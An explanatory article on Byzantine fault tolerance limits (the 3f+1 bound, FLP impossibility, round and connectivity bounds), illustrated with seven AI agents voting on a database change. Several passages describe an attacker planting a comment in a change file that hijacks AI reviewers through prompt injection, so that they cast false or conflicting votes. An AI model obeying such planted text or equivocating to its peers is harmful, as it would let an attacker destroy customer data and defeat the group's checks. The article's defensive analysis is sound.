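# Byzantine Fault Tolerance Limits in Multi-Agent AI Systems

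## Faults, agreement and timing

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to agree on an acceptable decision while some members behave arbitrarily, for example by stopping, sending wrong data, or sending different data to different members. Researchers worked out the core of the theory around 1980 for computers that fly aircraft, and engineers have since applied it to replicated databases and blockchains. It applies equally to groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read messages, call software tools and act on the results. Two theorems limit what any protocol (the rules for who sends what to whom, and when to decide) can guarantee such a group. In the basic setting, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f members that behave arbitrarily. When there is no limit on how long messages take to arrive, no deterministic protocol can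 guarantee that the group will ever finish deciding, even if only one member might stop.

Suppose seven AI agents manage a company's production database, and an engineer proposes a change that deletes a column from the table of customer accounts. Each agent checks the change with its own tools and proposes either "approve" or "reject". The agents exchange proposals, and each then makes a final decision. If they all decide to approve, one agent runs the change and the other six adjust the services they manage. A split would do more damage than either unanimous decision. If the agent that runs the change decides to approve while three others decide to reject, those three leave their services writing to a column that no longer exists.

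The number of agents is n, here 7, and f is the largest number that may be faulty. The designer assumes a value for f, and the guarantees no longer hold if more agents than that are faulty. Seven agents is the minimum for f = 2, since 3f + 1 = 7. Agents have no advance information about which others are faulty, or whether any are.

### What can go wrong with an agent

An agent has a crash fault when it stops and sends nothing more. Suppose one of the seven agents starts a test run through a tool and the call hangs. The agent keeps waiting for the result and never sends its vote. An agent may also stop halfway through sending its vote, so that three of the other agents receive it and three do not, but every vote it did send was genuine.

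A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol, including lying. For example, an attacker might plant a comment in the file that describes the database change, instructing any AI reviewer to get the change through. An agent that follows such injected instructions is under the attacker's control. It can cast a false vote or, worse, equivocate, which means sending conflicting messages to different agents. Suppose an attacker has hijacked two of the seven agents, three of the others favour approval, two favour rejection, and each agent decides by majority vote. The hijacked pair send "approve" to two of the non-faulty agents, which count five to two for approval. They send "reject" to the other three, which count four to three for rejection. The five non-faulty agents therefore reach opposite decisions even though they all followed the protocol.

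An agent may instead misread the request. It might take "drop the column" to mean hiding the column from a report, judge the change harmless, and send "approve" to every other agent. This is a semantic error, a wrong judgement by an agent that follows the protocol, and the agent is non-faulty under the theory. A protocol can therefore work correctly while all seven agents approve a change that destroys customer data. The other agents may be unable to tell this error from a hijacking, because a hijacked agent can also send "approve" to everyone. A cautious designer still counts the hijacked agent towards f, because it could send conflicting messages in the next round.

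### Where the problem came from

Equivocation can occur without an attacker, and engineers first encountered it in broken hardware. In his lecture slides *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport begins his account with the oil embargo of the 1970s. He explains that aerodynamically unstable aeroplanes burn less fuel, but only a computer can fly them, and if it stops for 20 milliseconds "the wings fall off". According to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked SRI, a Californian research institute, in 1973 to build an experimental computer dependable enough for the job. The project was called SIFT.

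The standard method at the time was to run three computers and follow the majority. Lamport shows how this fails when one computer is faulty. Each computer reads a sensor, sends its reading to the other two, and decides from the three readings. Computer A, which is faulty, sends 777 to B and 10777 to C. B and C then decide from different sets of readings, and one orders a dive while the other orders a climb.

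*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the same problem with clocks. Three clocks are synchronised by each adjusting to the median of the three values it reads. Clock C is faulty, and its signal is so degraded that clock A reads it as slightly earlier than A's own time, while clock B reads it as slightly later than B's own. Each working clock's own time is then the median, so neither adjusts, and the two drift apart until the system fails. Such a failure is improbable, but no test can measure a failure rate as small as an aircraft requires, so the SIFT team ruled out only behaviour they could prove was improbable enough. The argument is at least as strong for an agent acting on injected instructions, because nobody can assign a probability to what it will do next.

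Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) stated the problem in general form in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* and proved how many processors are needed to solve it. In his note on the paper, Lamport says that people often unfairly credit him with inventing the problem, which the SIFT staff had formulated before he arrived at SRI. He had, however, discovered such faults independently.

Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold it as a story about generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, who must agree on whether to attack. Lamport wanted a story because he had seen how much attention a story had brought to a rival problem. In his note on the paper, he recalls that the generals were Albanian at first, until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

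### What the group must achieve

Consensus is the task of the seven agents in its exact form. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) characterises it by three properties:

- Agreement: no two non-faulty agents decide differently.
- Validity: the decision is one that the agents' proposals permit.
- Termination: every non-faulty agent eventually decides.

Agreement, validity and termination apply only to non-faulty agents. Validity excludes trivial solutions. Without it, seven agents could always decide "reject" without reading anything and still meet the other two conditions.

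Validity is also the property that designers most often have to choose themselves. A common rule for a yes-or-no vote requires that if all non-faulty agents propose the same value, the group decides that value. Two hijacked agents then cannot push the change through against five that reject it. The rule is weaker when there are more than two options. If "defer" is added as a third option, and three non-faulty agents propose "approve", two propose "reject" and the two hijacked agents propose "defer", the rule allows the group to decide "defer" because the non-faulty agents did not all agree. A stricter rule prevents this by requiring the decision to be a value that some non-faulty agent proposed.

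*Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) treats every such validity rule as a set of permitted values determined by the non-faulty members' inputs, and notes that changing the rule can change the conditions under which the problem is solvable. *On the Validity of Consensus* classes a rule as trivial if some decision is admissible whatever the members propose. The rule "rejecting is always acceptable" is trivial in this sense, because agents can satisfy it by always rejecting, without exchanging any messages.

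A validity rule of this kind doesn't guarantee a good decision. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a bad plan to be adopted, but chose not to define what makes a plan bad. They relied instead on a majority vote, reasoning that traitors can swing it only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. This reasoning is shaky for a database change. If two of five careful reviewers have found a bug that the other three missed, the vote is close, but approval is still a mistake.

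In the generals' version of the task, a single commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. The seven agents can build consensus from a procedure that meets these conditions. They run it seven times, with each agent as commander once and its proposal as the order, and every non-faulty agent ends up with the same list of seven votes. Each then takes the majority of its list, so they all reach the same decision. If all five non-faulty agents propose "reject", at least five of the seven entries are "reject", so the two hijacked agents cannot change the result.

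Agreement and validity are safety properties, which require that nothing wrong is ever decided. A breach happens at a definite moment, and an engineer can find it in the logs. Termination is a liveness property, which requires that a decision eventually comes. An engineer can't prove a breach of it from a finite log, because the missing decision might still arrive later. For a database, most engineers would rather risk liveness than safety, since a change that waits overnight only causes a delay, while contradictory decisions can destroy data. The flight controls of an unstable aeroplane need both properties, because a late correction can also cause a crash.

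### What the agents know about delay

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) distinguishes systems by their limits on how long a message takes and how far the processors' speeds can differ. A synchronous system has known limits on both, while an asynchronous system has no fixed limits. Partial synchrony lies in between and has two versions. In one, the limits exist but nobody knows them beforehand. In the other, which is the usual meaning today, the limits hold only after some unknown time.

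The time an AI agent spends reasoning and calling tools matters as much as network delay. Seven agents on reserved machines, with a hard cap on the length of every answer and tool call, come close to a synchronous system, because the operator can work out the longest time a vote can take. If an agent may pause to ask a human for clarification, and the human's reply has no time limit, the system is asynchronous. Partial synchrony usually best describes agents that call a commercial model over the internet. Answers normally arrive within seconds, but an outage can delay them for any length of time, and nobody can predict when the service will recover. DISC (2007), the distributed-computing conference that announced a prize for the 1988 paper, credited it with helping engineers see that a system can maintain safety at all times and make progress during stable periods.

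In a synchronous system, an agent can use a missing message to detect a fault. Lamport and colleagues calculate the deadline for a message from μ, the longest time that a non-faulty member needs to produce and deliver it, and τ, the largest difference between any two non-faulty clocks. If a non-faulty sender begins to produce a message by time T on its own clock, the message will arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. For example, if voting opens at 12:00:00, μ is 90 seconds and τ is one second, an agent that has not received another agent's vote by 12:01:31 can conclude that the other agent is faulty. In an asynchronous system it can never conclude this, because it cannot distinguish a hung tool call from a slow one.

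Cutting agents off after 90 seconds does not make a system synchronous. If a non-faulty agent sometimes needs 95 seconds, the cut-off makes it look faulty, and the designer has to count it towards f.

### Knowing the sender and proving it to others

Over an authenticated channel, the receiver knows who sent a message. If the message is also signed, others can check the signature, so the receiver can pass the message on as proof of who sent it. Later results depend on this difference.

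Suppose a hijacked agent F sends "approve" to agent A and "reject" to agent B, and A and B tell each other what they received. With authenticated channels alone, B knows that the report of an "approve" vote came from A, but cannot tell whether F sent conflicting votes or A is lying about F. If agents must sign their votes, A and B can exchange the signed messages and both see that F is faulty, provided that nobody else can sign as F. Pease and colleagues, who call such a signature an authenticator, note that a faulty member can still lie about its own value or refuse to relay what others told it, but cannot alter what it relays without being detected.

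Agent systems can provide weaker authentication than they appear to. Two agents that share a secret key have only an authenticated channel. The receiver cannot prove to a third agent who wrote a message, because it holds the same key and could have written the message itself. A central orchestrator, a program that carries messages between agents and labels each with its sender's name, is another component that can fail. Lamport and colleagues note that when messages pass through intermediate nodes in a switching network, the designer must also consider faults in those nodes, which brings back the original problem. If the agents read one another's messages as one running text, an agent that can insert a false name label can impersonate another, so the system no longer provides even an authenticated channel.

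How strong a signature has to be depends on the fault. For random malfunction, Lamport and colleagues offer a scheme that takes very little computation. The sender treats the message as a number, multiplies it by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder modulo P, a large power of two. A broken processor that does not hold the secret number then produces the right signature for a given message with probability 1/P. Against what they call malicious intelligence, the signature has to be cryptographic. AI agents need this stronger kind because attackers can hijack them through prompt injection. Even a cryptographic signature proves only a message's origin, and a hijacked agent that still holds its key will validly sign whatever the attacker wants. Anyone who has seen a signed message can also send it again, so each vote needs a unique number to prevent a signed "approve" for one database change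 from being reused for the next.

### Questions to settle before any bound applies

A claim that seven agents "tolerate two faulty members" has no definite meaning until the designer has answered four questions.

1. What must the group decide, and which decisions do the proposals permit? "Approve or reject, and follow the non-faulty agents whenever they are unanimous" is an answer. "Make the right call" is not, because no protocol can check it.
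2. Which faults can occur, and in how many agents at once? Lamport and colleagues concede that assumptions about the type of failure are the only way to make fault tolerance cheaper, and that the usual one is that a computer may fall silent but never answers wrongly. That assumption is hard to defend for an agent that reads text written by outsiders.
3. What do the agents know about delay? The answer has to cover the slowest model call and tool call of a non-faulty agent, on a bad day as well as a normal one.
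4. What can one agent prove to another about a third? If the answer is "nothing", the agents have at best authenticated channels, and the limit of 3f + 1 applies in full.

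## How many agents are needed to tolerate f Byzantine ones

In a synchronous system where every agent can message every other directly and messages are unsigned, a protocol can guarantee consensus despite f Byzantine agents if and only if the total number of agents, n, is at least 3f + 1. Pease and colleagues proved this in 1980 by giving a protocol for every group of at least 3f + 1 agents and showing that none works for a smaller group, even with unlimited rounds. In each round, every agent sends its messages and then waits until a deadline for everyone else's.

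The result contradicted the general assumption among engineers that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty processor, as Lamport recalls in his note on the paper by Pease and colleagues. The required number stays the same under partial synchrony, as a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

Take three agents that review the database change, with A as commander and B and C as lieutenants. B receives "approve" from A. B then asks C what A ordered, and C answers "reject". Two different situations fit what B has received:

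- A is non-faulty and ordered "approve" to both. C is lying about it. B must approve, because non-faulty agents have to obey a non-faulty commander.
- A is faulty. It sent "approve" to B and "reject" to C, and C is reporting truthfully.

B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must approve in both. When A is faulty, C receives "reject" from A and a report from B that A ordered "approve". C cannot rule out that A is honest and B is faulty, so it must reject. The two non-faulty agents therefore make opposite decisions.

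Lamport and colleagues give this argument but warn readers to be very suspicious of it. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors than this one. The argument covers only one exchange of reports, while a proof must show that no protocol can expose the liar, even with more questions and cross-checks.

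### The ring of six

*Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a proof short enough to follow in full. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Distributed Algorithms* (2009) present it step by step.

Suppose that some protocol does let three agents A, B and C reach consensus when one of them may be faulty. The protocol amounts to three programs, one for each agent. An engineer could install every program twice and connect the six copies in a ring:

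A – B – C – A′ – B′ – C′ – (back to A)

A, B and C start with the proposal "reject", and A′, B′ and C′ start with "approve". Every copy has the two neighbours that its program requires. A, for example, is linked to B and C′, and runs as if C′ were the only C. The six programs exchange messages and behave in some definite way, but the ring isn't assumed to solve consensus or any other problem. The proof works out what the programs decide by looking at neighbouring pairs.

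B and C decide "reject" in the ring because they cannot distinguish it from an ordinary group of three in which they are non-faulty, both propose "reject", and A is faulty. In that group, A privately runs copies of the other four members of the ring, A′, B′, C′ and A, linked in that order. It sends C whatever A′ would send in the ring, sends B whatever A would send, and feeds their replies back into the copies. B and C therefore receive exactly the messages they receive in the ring, so they make the same decisions in both. The group of three is a legal run of the protocol with one fault, and both non-faulty agents proposed "reject", so by validity they decide "reject".

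**A′ and B′.** Suppose A′ and B′ are non-faulty, and a faulty C behaves like the ring's C towards A′ and like the ring's C′ towards B′. Both A′ and B′ proposed "approve", so they decide "approve" both here and in the ring.

Finally, let C and A′ be non-faulty and let B be faulty, behaving towards C as B does in the ring and towards A′ as B′ does. C and A′ have different proposals, so validity does not restrict what they decide, but agreement requires them to decide the same value. In the ring, C decides "reject" and A′ decides "approve", which is a contradiction, so no such protocol exists.

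The argument makes no assumption about what the messages contain. It would still hold if three language-model agents questioned each other for hours, demanding reasons and looking for inconsistencies, because the faulty agent answers every question exactly as a genuine agent would. It applies as long as each agent can rely only on its own proposal and the messages it receives. A trustworthy log that let B read what A sent to C would be an extra component outside the theorem's assumptions.

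The limit depends on the faulty agent being able to imitate the others. A second post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives the modern reading of the result, that the limit holds when the adversary can simulate n + f agents. In the ring, n + f is 3 + 1 = 4, which is the number of copies each faulty agent runs. Signatures prevent the imitation because a faulty agent cannot sign as a non-faulty one. Proof of work may also prevent it, because taking part requires computation. An attacker who controls one AI agent and knows which models and prompts the others use can probably run convincing copies of them.

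Random sampling doesn't help much either. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the copies in the ring may decide differently from run to run. But in every run, at least one of three requirements fails: B and C both reject, A′ and B′ both approve, and C and A′ agree. The three requirements' failure probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one third or more. If the agents make their random choices independently, at least one of the three faulty agents described above makes the protocol fail with at least that probability.

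### From three agents to 3f

Suppose the company switches off one of its seven agents but still wants to tolerate two hijacked ones. It would need a protocol for n = 6 and f = 2. If one existed, three machines could run it with two agents each. Each machine gives both of its agents the machine's proposal, passes messages between them internally, and sends the rest to the machines that run the recipients. When one of its agents decides, the machine adopts that decision.

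If one machine is faulty, at most two of the six agents are faulty, and the protocol tolerates two. The four agents on the other machines therefore all decide the same value. If both non-faulty machines proposed "reject", all four of those agents did too, and the decision is "reject". The three machines would have reached consensus with one of them faulty, which the ring argument rules out. The same construction works for any n from 3 to 3f, because the agents can be split into three groups of one to f members each.

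The case of two agents with f = 1 needs a separate argument. If their proposals differ, each agent must allow that the other may be faulty, and validity then requires it to decide its own proposal. The two agents therefore reach different decisions even when neither is faulty.

The number of agents needed stays the same under a weaker validity rule that applies only when every agent is non-faulty. The ring of six no longer gives a contradiction under this rule, because each pair of neighbours sees a run with a fault in it. MIT OpenCourseWare instead uses a much longer ring, where the agents in one half propose "reject" and those in the other half propose "approve". Any two neighbours must still agree, so the whole ring reaches the same decision, say "approve". But an agent deep inside the "reject" half decides before any information from the other half can reach it. As far as it can tell,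 every agent proposed "reject" and none is faulty, so it must decide "reject", which is a contradiction.

Approximate agreement also needs 3f + 1 agents. Lamport and colleagues prove this for generals who may attack up to ten minutes apart. Suppose three generals could agree on an approximate time despite one traitor. The commander could then send one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose result is close to either hour would act on it. One whose result falls in between would follow the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. The three generals would then reach exact agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible.

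### How four agents succeed

The problem becomes solvable with one more agent, for a total of 3f + 1. The 1982 algorithm of Lamport and colleagues simplifies a procedure that Shostak found for four processors and Pease extended to larger groups. The algorithm requires that every message arrive unaltered and that the receiver know who sent it and notice when an expected message is missing. Lamport and colleagues call these messages oral because the sender can put anything into them.

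For n = 4 and f = 1, the commander sends an order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant reports the order it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its own order and the two reports. A missing message or the lack of a majority counts as "reject".

Let A be the commander and suppose an attacker has hijacked the lieutenant D.

1. A sends "approve" to B, C and D.
2. B reports "approve" to C and D.
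3. C reports "approve" to B and D.
4. D reports "reject" to B and C.

B and C each hold two approvals and one rejection, and they approve, as A ordered.

Now suppose instead that A is the hijacked agent.

1. A sends "approve" to B and C, and "reject" to D.
2. B reports "approve" to C and D.
3. C reports "approve" to B and D.
4. D truthfully reports "reject" to B and C.

| Faulty agent | Receiver | Order from A | Reports from the other lieutenants | Result |
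|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | approve | C: approve, D: reject | approve |
| D | C | approve | B: approve, D: reject | approve |
| A | B | approve | C: approve, D: reject | approve |
| A | C | approve | B: approve, D: reject | approve |
| A | D | reject | B: approve, C: approve | approve |

B receives the same messages in both runs, so it can't tell whether A or D is lying, just as in the group of three, but it no longer needs to know. When A is honest, A's order and C's truthful report outvote D's lie. When A is faulty, all three lieutenants are honest, so they exchange their orders truthfully and take the majority of the same three values, whatever A sent. In a group of three, the same procedure leaves B with one "approve" and one "reject", and no third value to break the tie.

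One order requires nine messages, three from the commander and six reports. A full vote, in which each of the four agents is commander once, requires 36.

### The algorithm for larger groups

With f = 2, simple reports are not enough, because the commander and one lieutenant may both be lying, and the lieutenant can give different reports to different agents. The algorithm therefore runs recursively. Each lieutenant distributes the order it received by acting as the commander of a smaller run, which excludes the original commander and has one fewer level of relaying. At the bottom level, agents accept what they receive.

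The proof that this works for n ≥ 3f + 1 is by induction on f. If the commander is faulty, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are. There are at least 3f lieutenants, which is more than 3(f − 1), so the smaller runs succeed. All non-faulty lieutenants therefore obtain the same list of values and take the same majority.

When the commander is non-faulty, all f faulty agents may be among the lieutenants, which can be too many for the smaller runs to guarantee agreement on what a faulty lieutenant reports. Lamport and colleagues therefore prove a more limited result. With m levels of relaying, non-faulty lieutenants accept a non-faulty commander's order whenever n > 2f + m. Each smaller run has one fewer agent and one fewer level, so the inequality still holds and non-faulty lieutenants accept one another's reports. They are a majority of the lieutenants, since n − 1 > 2f. At the top level m equals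 f, and the condition becomes n > 3f.

The number of messages this method needs rises steeply as n and f grow. One order takes (n − 1) + (n − 1)(n − 2) + … messages, with f + 1 terms in the sum. For seven agents and f = 2, that is 6 + 30 + 120 = 156, and a full vote with seven orders takes 1,092. This is practical for seven agents because an ordinary program can relay votes without calling a model, but thirteen agents with f = 4 would need over 1.4 million messages for one vote. These counts apply only to this algorithm. Dolev et al. (1982) found one without signatures whose communication grows only polynomially, but it takes 2f + 3 rounds.

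### How many rounds it takes

The oral-messages algorithm uses f + 1 rounds, and Fischer and Lynch (1982) showed in *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* that no deterministic protocol can always finish in fewer. This limit holds even if agents can only crash, provided at least two agents remain non-faulty.

The case f = 1 shows why. Suppose three agents, one of which may crash, always decide after a single round. If all three propose "reject" and none crashes, they decide "reject". We then change this run one small step at a time.

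1. Remove the message from agent 1 to agent 2, as if agent 1 had crashed partway through sending. Agent 3 receives the same messages as before and still rejects, so agent 2 must also reject.
2. Remove the message from agent 1 to agent 3. This time agent 2 notices no difference and still rejects, so agent 3 must too.
3. Agent 1 now sends nothing, so its proposal can change to "approve" without affecting what the others receive.
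4. Put its two messages back, one at a time. At each step one of the other agents notices no change, and the decision remains "reject".

Repeating these steps for agents 2 and 3 leads to a run in which every agent proposes "approve", none crashes, and the group still decides "reject", which violates validity. A second round breaks this chain of runs, because agent 2 can tell agent 3 that a message was missing. With f faults, a longer chain of the same kind shows that f rounds are not enough.

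In the database change example, an agent could wait up to 91 seconds before counting a message as missing. Tolerating two Byzantine agents takes three rounds, and if a model reads and answers the messages in every round, they take just over four and a half minutes in the worst case. Rounds that an ordinary program handles can have much shorter deadlines.

Randomised protocols for synchronous systems can finish in a constant expected number of rounds, regardless of group size, according to a third post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019). A run of f + 1 rounds is still possible, but its probability falls exponentially. Some protocols also stop early when few agents fail. For crash faults, MIT OpenCourseWare describes one that tolerates f crashes but needs only f′ + 2 rounds if f′ agents actually crash, and never more than f + 1.

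### How many links the group needs

So far, every agent could message every other directly. When some links are missing, agreement also depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects the network or leaves a single agent. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement is possible if and only if the number of faulty agents is below a third of the group and below half of the connectivity. Tolerating f faulty agents therefore requires a connectivity of at least 2f + 1.

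A connectivity of 2f + 1 is enough because messages can travel by several routes. Suppose agent 1 has no direct link to agent 5. At least 2f + 1 routes run between them with no intermediate agent in common, and agent 1 sends its message along all of them. The f faulty agents can corrupt at most f routes, so agent 5 takes the value that arrives on the majority. The group can then run any protocol designed for direct links.

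A version of the ring argument applies with lower connectivity. Four agents connected in a square, where agents 2 and 4 separate agent 1 from agent 3, cannot tolerate even one faulty agent, although four fully connected agents can. The argument joins two copies of the square into a ring of eight, numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 1′, 2′, 3′, 4′, with "reject" as the proposal in the first half and "approve" in the second. Agents 1, 2 and 3 behave as they would in the square if agent 4 were faulty, so they must reject. Agents 1′, 2′ and 3′ must approve for the same reason. But agents 3′, 4′ and 1 behave as they would if agent 2 were faulty, so 3′ and 1 must agree, which is a contradiction because 3′ approves and 1 rejects.

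This condition matters for AI agents because few agent systems link every agent to every other. If seven agents communicate only through an orchestrator, removing it disconnects them all, so the connectivity is 1. The group then tolerates no Byzantine member unless the designer assumes that the orchestrator cannot be one. A pipeline in which each agent passes its work to the next also has a connectivity of 1. To tolerate two Byzantine agents, a group of seven needs a connectivity of 5, so each agent may lack a direct link to at most one other.

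| f | Smallest n | Group sizes that tolerate f and no more | Minimum rounds, worst case | Minimum connectivity | Oral-messages algorithm: messages per order at smallest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4–6 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 7–9 | 3 | 5 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 10–12 | 4 | 7 | 3,609 |
| 4 | 13 | 13–15 | 5 | 9 | 108,384 |

An eighth or ninth agent does not raise the number of faults that a group of seven can tolerate.

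### Common misstatements

The condition is n ≥ 3f + 1, or equivalently n > 3f, and people often get it wrong by one. Writing "n > 3f + 1" would require five agents to tolerate one fault, when four are enough. The Decentralized Thoughts post about simulation has the opposite error. It says agreement is impossible when f > n/3, but agreement is also impossible when f = n/3, as with one faulty agent out of three. A group can therefore tolerate faults in fewer than a third of its members, and "up to a third" is wrong whenever n is a multiple of three.

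*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) makes a more serious mistake. It states the theorem correctly but explains 3f + 1 as the condition under which honest agents can form a strict majority. Honest agents already have a strict majority when there are 2f + 1 agents in total. For example, a group of three with one Byzantine agent has an honest majority but still cannot guarantee consensus.

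The proof by Pease and colleagues contains a better explanation. Any two sets of more than (n + f)/2 agents have more than f members in common, so they share at least one non-faulty agent. If a value needs the support of such a set, two conflicting values cannot both get it, because the shared non-faulty agent tells everyone the same thing. But the faulty agents may refuse to support anything, so the n − f non-faulty agents must be able to form such a set without them. That requires n − f > (n + f)/2, which simplifies to n > 3f.

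When a third of the agents are Byzantine, the theorem guarantees only that every protocol fails under some behaviour by some set of f agents, not that every attack succeeds. Anand and Pappas ran 15 honest agents on a small Llama model and asked them to agree on an integer from 0 to 50, while a growing number of hostile agents tried to prevent agreement. With f attackers, a filter removed the f lowest and f highest values before each new proposal. The guarantee covers at most seven attackers in a group with 15 honest agents, but the filtered group still agreed in nearly every trial with more.

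This result is consistent with the theorem and is weak evidence that such a group is safe. The attackers did not know about the filter and proposed values near the ends of the range, which the filter removes. As Anand and Pappas point out, attackers who chose values within the honest agents' range could evade it. The attackers also broadcast a single value to everybody in each round, so they never equivocated, and the ring argument depends on equivocation. A test against such attackers can't show that a group with n ≤ 3f tolerates f Byzantine agents, because the proof describes an attack that works.

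## Why agreement may never finish when messages have no deadline

The oral-messages algorithm relies on deadlines. If an agent has received no vote from another by the end of a round, it counts the missing vote as "reject" and continues. In an asynchronous system no deadline is safe, because a non-faulty agent may take longer than any limit the designer picks.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol satisfies agreement, non-triviality and termination in every admissible run of an asynchronous system of two or more agents in which one agent may crash. The theorem is usually called FLP, after their initials.

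A run is one possible history of the protocol. It is admissible if at most one agent crashes and every message sent to a non-faulty agent eventually arrives. In a deterministic protocol, an agent's next step depends only on its proposal and the sequence of messages it has received. Agreement has its usual meaning, but the other two requirements are weaker than a designer would want, which makes the theorem stronger. Non-triviality replaces validity and requires only that "approve" and "reject" are both possible outcomes, perhaps from different proposals. Termination requires only that some agent eventually decides. *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (2026) derives the same result from a broader theorem, again requiring only that at least two outcomes are possible.

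The theorem also holds under better conditions than real agents have. It assumes that the network never loses, alters or duplicates a message, that memory is unlimited, and that the faulty agent stops but never lies. Signatures therefore don't help, as Roughgarden (2021) points out in *Foundations of Blockchains*, because a crashed agent sends no false messages. Adding agents doesn't help either, since seventy agents, one of which may crash, face the same limit as seven. Agents that write to a shared file instead of sending messages face a similar limit. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* cites a proof of this by Loui and Abu-Amara for shared memory, although storage with stronger operations than reading and writing can avoid the limit.

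### How a vote can go on forever

If no agent could crash, consensus would be easy even without deadlines. Each agent would wait for all the proposals and choose the majority. When an agent may crash, waiting for everyone is unsafe. The lecture slides *FLP* describe the dilemma with two agents. If A waits for B's message, it may wait forever, but if A decides alone, it may later find that B decided differently. Appointing a leader and adopting its proposal does not solve the problem because the leader may crash, as the lecture notes *Impossibility of Consensus* explain.

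Suppose agents A, B and C vote on the database change in rounds, and one of them may crash. No agent ever waits for more than one other agent.

1. Each agent sends its current preference to the other two and waits for the first preference to arrive. If it matches the agent's own, the agent nominates that value. Otherwise it nominates nothing.
2. Each agent sends its nomination, or the word "none", to the other two and again waits for the first to arrive. An agent that now holds two nominations for the same value decides that value, and takes part in one more round so that the others can finish. An agent that holds one nomination adopts it as its new preference. An agent that holds none adopts "reject".

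This protocol never produces conflicting decisions. A nomination requires two of the three agents to have the same preference, so no round can contain nominations for both values. If A decides "approve", two agents nominated "approve", and any agent that continues has received a nomination from at least one of them. The continuing agents therefore all enter the next round preferring "approve", and they decide it.

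Suppose A and C initially prefer "approve" and B prefers "reject". If A and C hear from each other first in both steps, they approve. If each agent first hears from one that disagrees with it, nobody nominates anything, all three switch to "reject", and they decide "reject" in the next round. A different order of arrival leaves the group where it started:

| Agent | Preference | First preference to arrive | Nomination | First nomination to arrive | New preference |
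|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | C: approve | approve | C: none | approve |
| B | reject | A: approve | none | C: none | reject |
| C | approve | B: reject | none | A: approve | approve |

If messages arrive in this order in every round, the vote never ends, even though no agent has crashed and no message is lost. If the designer changes the rule so that an agent with no nomination keeps its preference, the vote instead stalls whenever A and C both hear from B first.

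### Why every deterministic protocol has this problem

In their proof, Fischer and colleagues describe how far a vote has progressed using a configuration, a snapshot of everything the agents have stored and every message still on its way. In each step, one agent receives a message, computes, and sends messages. Because the protocol is deterministic, the outcome depends only on the proposals, the order of these steps and whether an agent crashes.

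A configuration is undecided, or bivalent, if the group could still end up either approving or rejecting. It is committed if only one outcome remains possible, even if no agent knows this yet. No agent has decided in an undecided configuration, because decisions are final. The three voters above start in an undecided configuration.

Suppose some protocol satisfies agreement, non-triviality and termination. It must have an undecided starting configuration. Take three agents and four sets of proposals. In the first set, all three agents propose "reject". A then switches to "approve", then B, then C. By validity, the group rejects in the first case and approves in the last. If every start were committed to one outcome, that outcome would have to flip at one of these switches, say B's. If B crashes before sending anything, A and C must still decide, and they receive the same messages whatever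 B proposed, so they reach the same decision from both starts. This contradicts one start being committed to rejection and the other to approval. Non-triviality would suffice in place of validity, because changing one proposal at a time leads from any set of proposals to any other.

Let m be any message still on its way to A in an undecided configuration. The harder part is to show that m can arrive, perhaps after some other messages, and leave the configuration undecided.

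Suppose instead that m commits the group whenever it arrives. If m arrived now, it would commit the group to, say, "reject". Since approval is still possible, there must be a series of other deliveries after which m would commit the group to "approve". Somewhere in that series, delivering a single message m′ switches the effect of m from rejection to approval, so at that point the group rejects if m arrives just before m′ and approves if m arrives just after it.

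If m goes to A and m′ goes to B, both orders of delivery produce the same configuration, because neither agent's state depends on when the other received its message. That configuration cannot be committed to both outcomes.

If both messages go to A, only A can tell which came first. Suppose A pauses before receiving either. B and C cannot tell whether A has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. Suppose they approve, and A then resumes and receives m, then m′. Because B and C acted without A, the group could have reached the same configuration if A had received both messages before they acted. In that order, m would already have committed the group to rejection, which contradicts the approval. If B and C had rejected instead, A could receive m′ first, which leads to the same contradiction. So m can arrive while the group remains undecided.

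Roughgarden's version of this step is easier to follow because it lets A lie about the order, but the original proof requires only that A stay silent. In both versions, an agent knows only what has reached it. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, gives this reliance on local information as a reason impossibility results are easier to prove for distributed algorithms than for sequential ones.

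The final part of the proof repeats this delivery forever. An admissible run requires messages to arrive, so the construction cannot prevent a decision by withholding them all. Instead, it delivers the oldest message still in transit in a way that keeps the group undecided, perhaps after delivering some newer ones. It then does the same with the oldest remaining message. A message with ten older ones ahead of it arrives within eleven repetitions. All agents keep working and every message arrives, but no agent ever decides, so the protocol does not satisfy termination after all.

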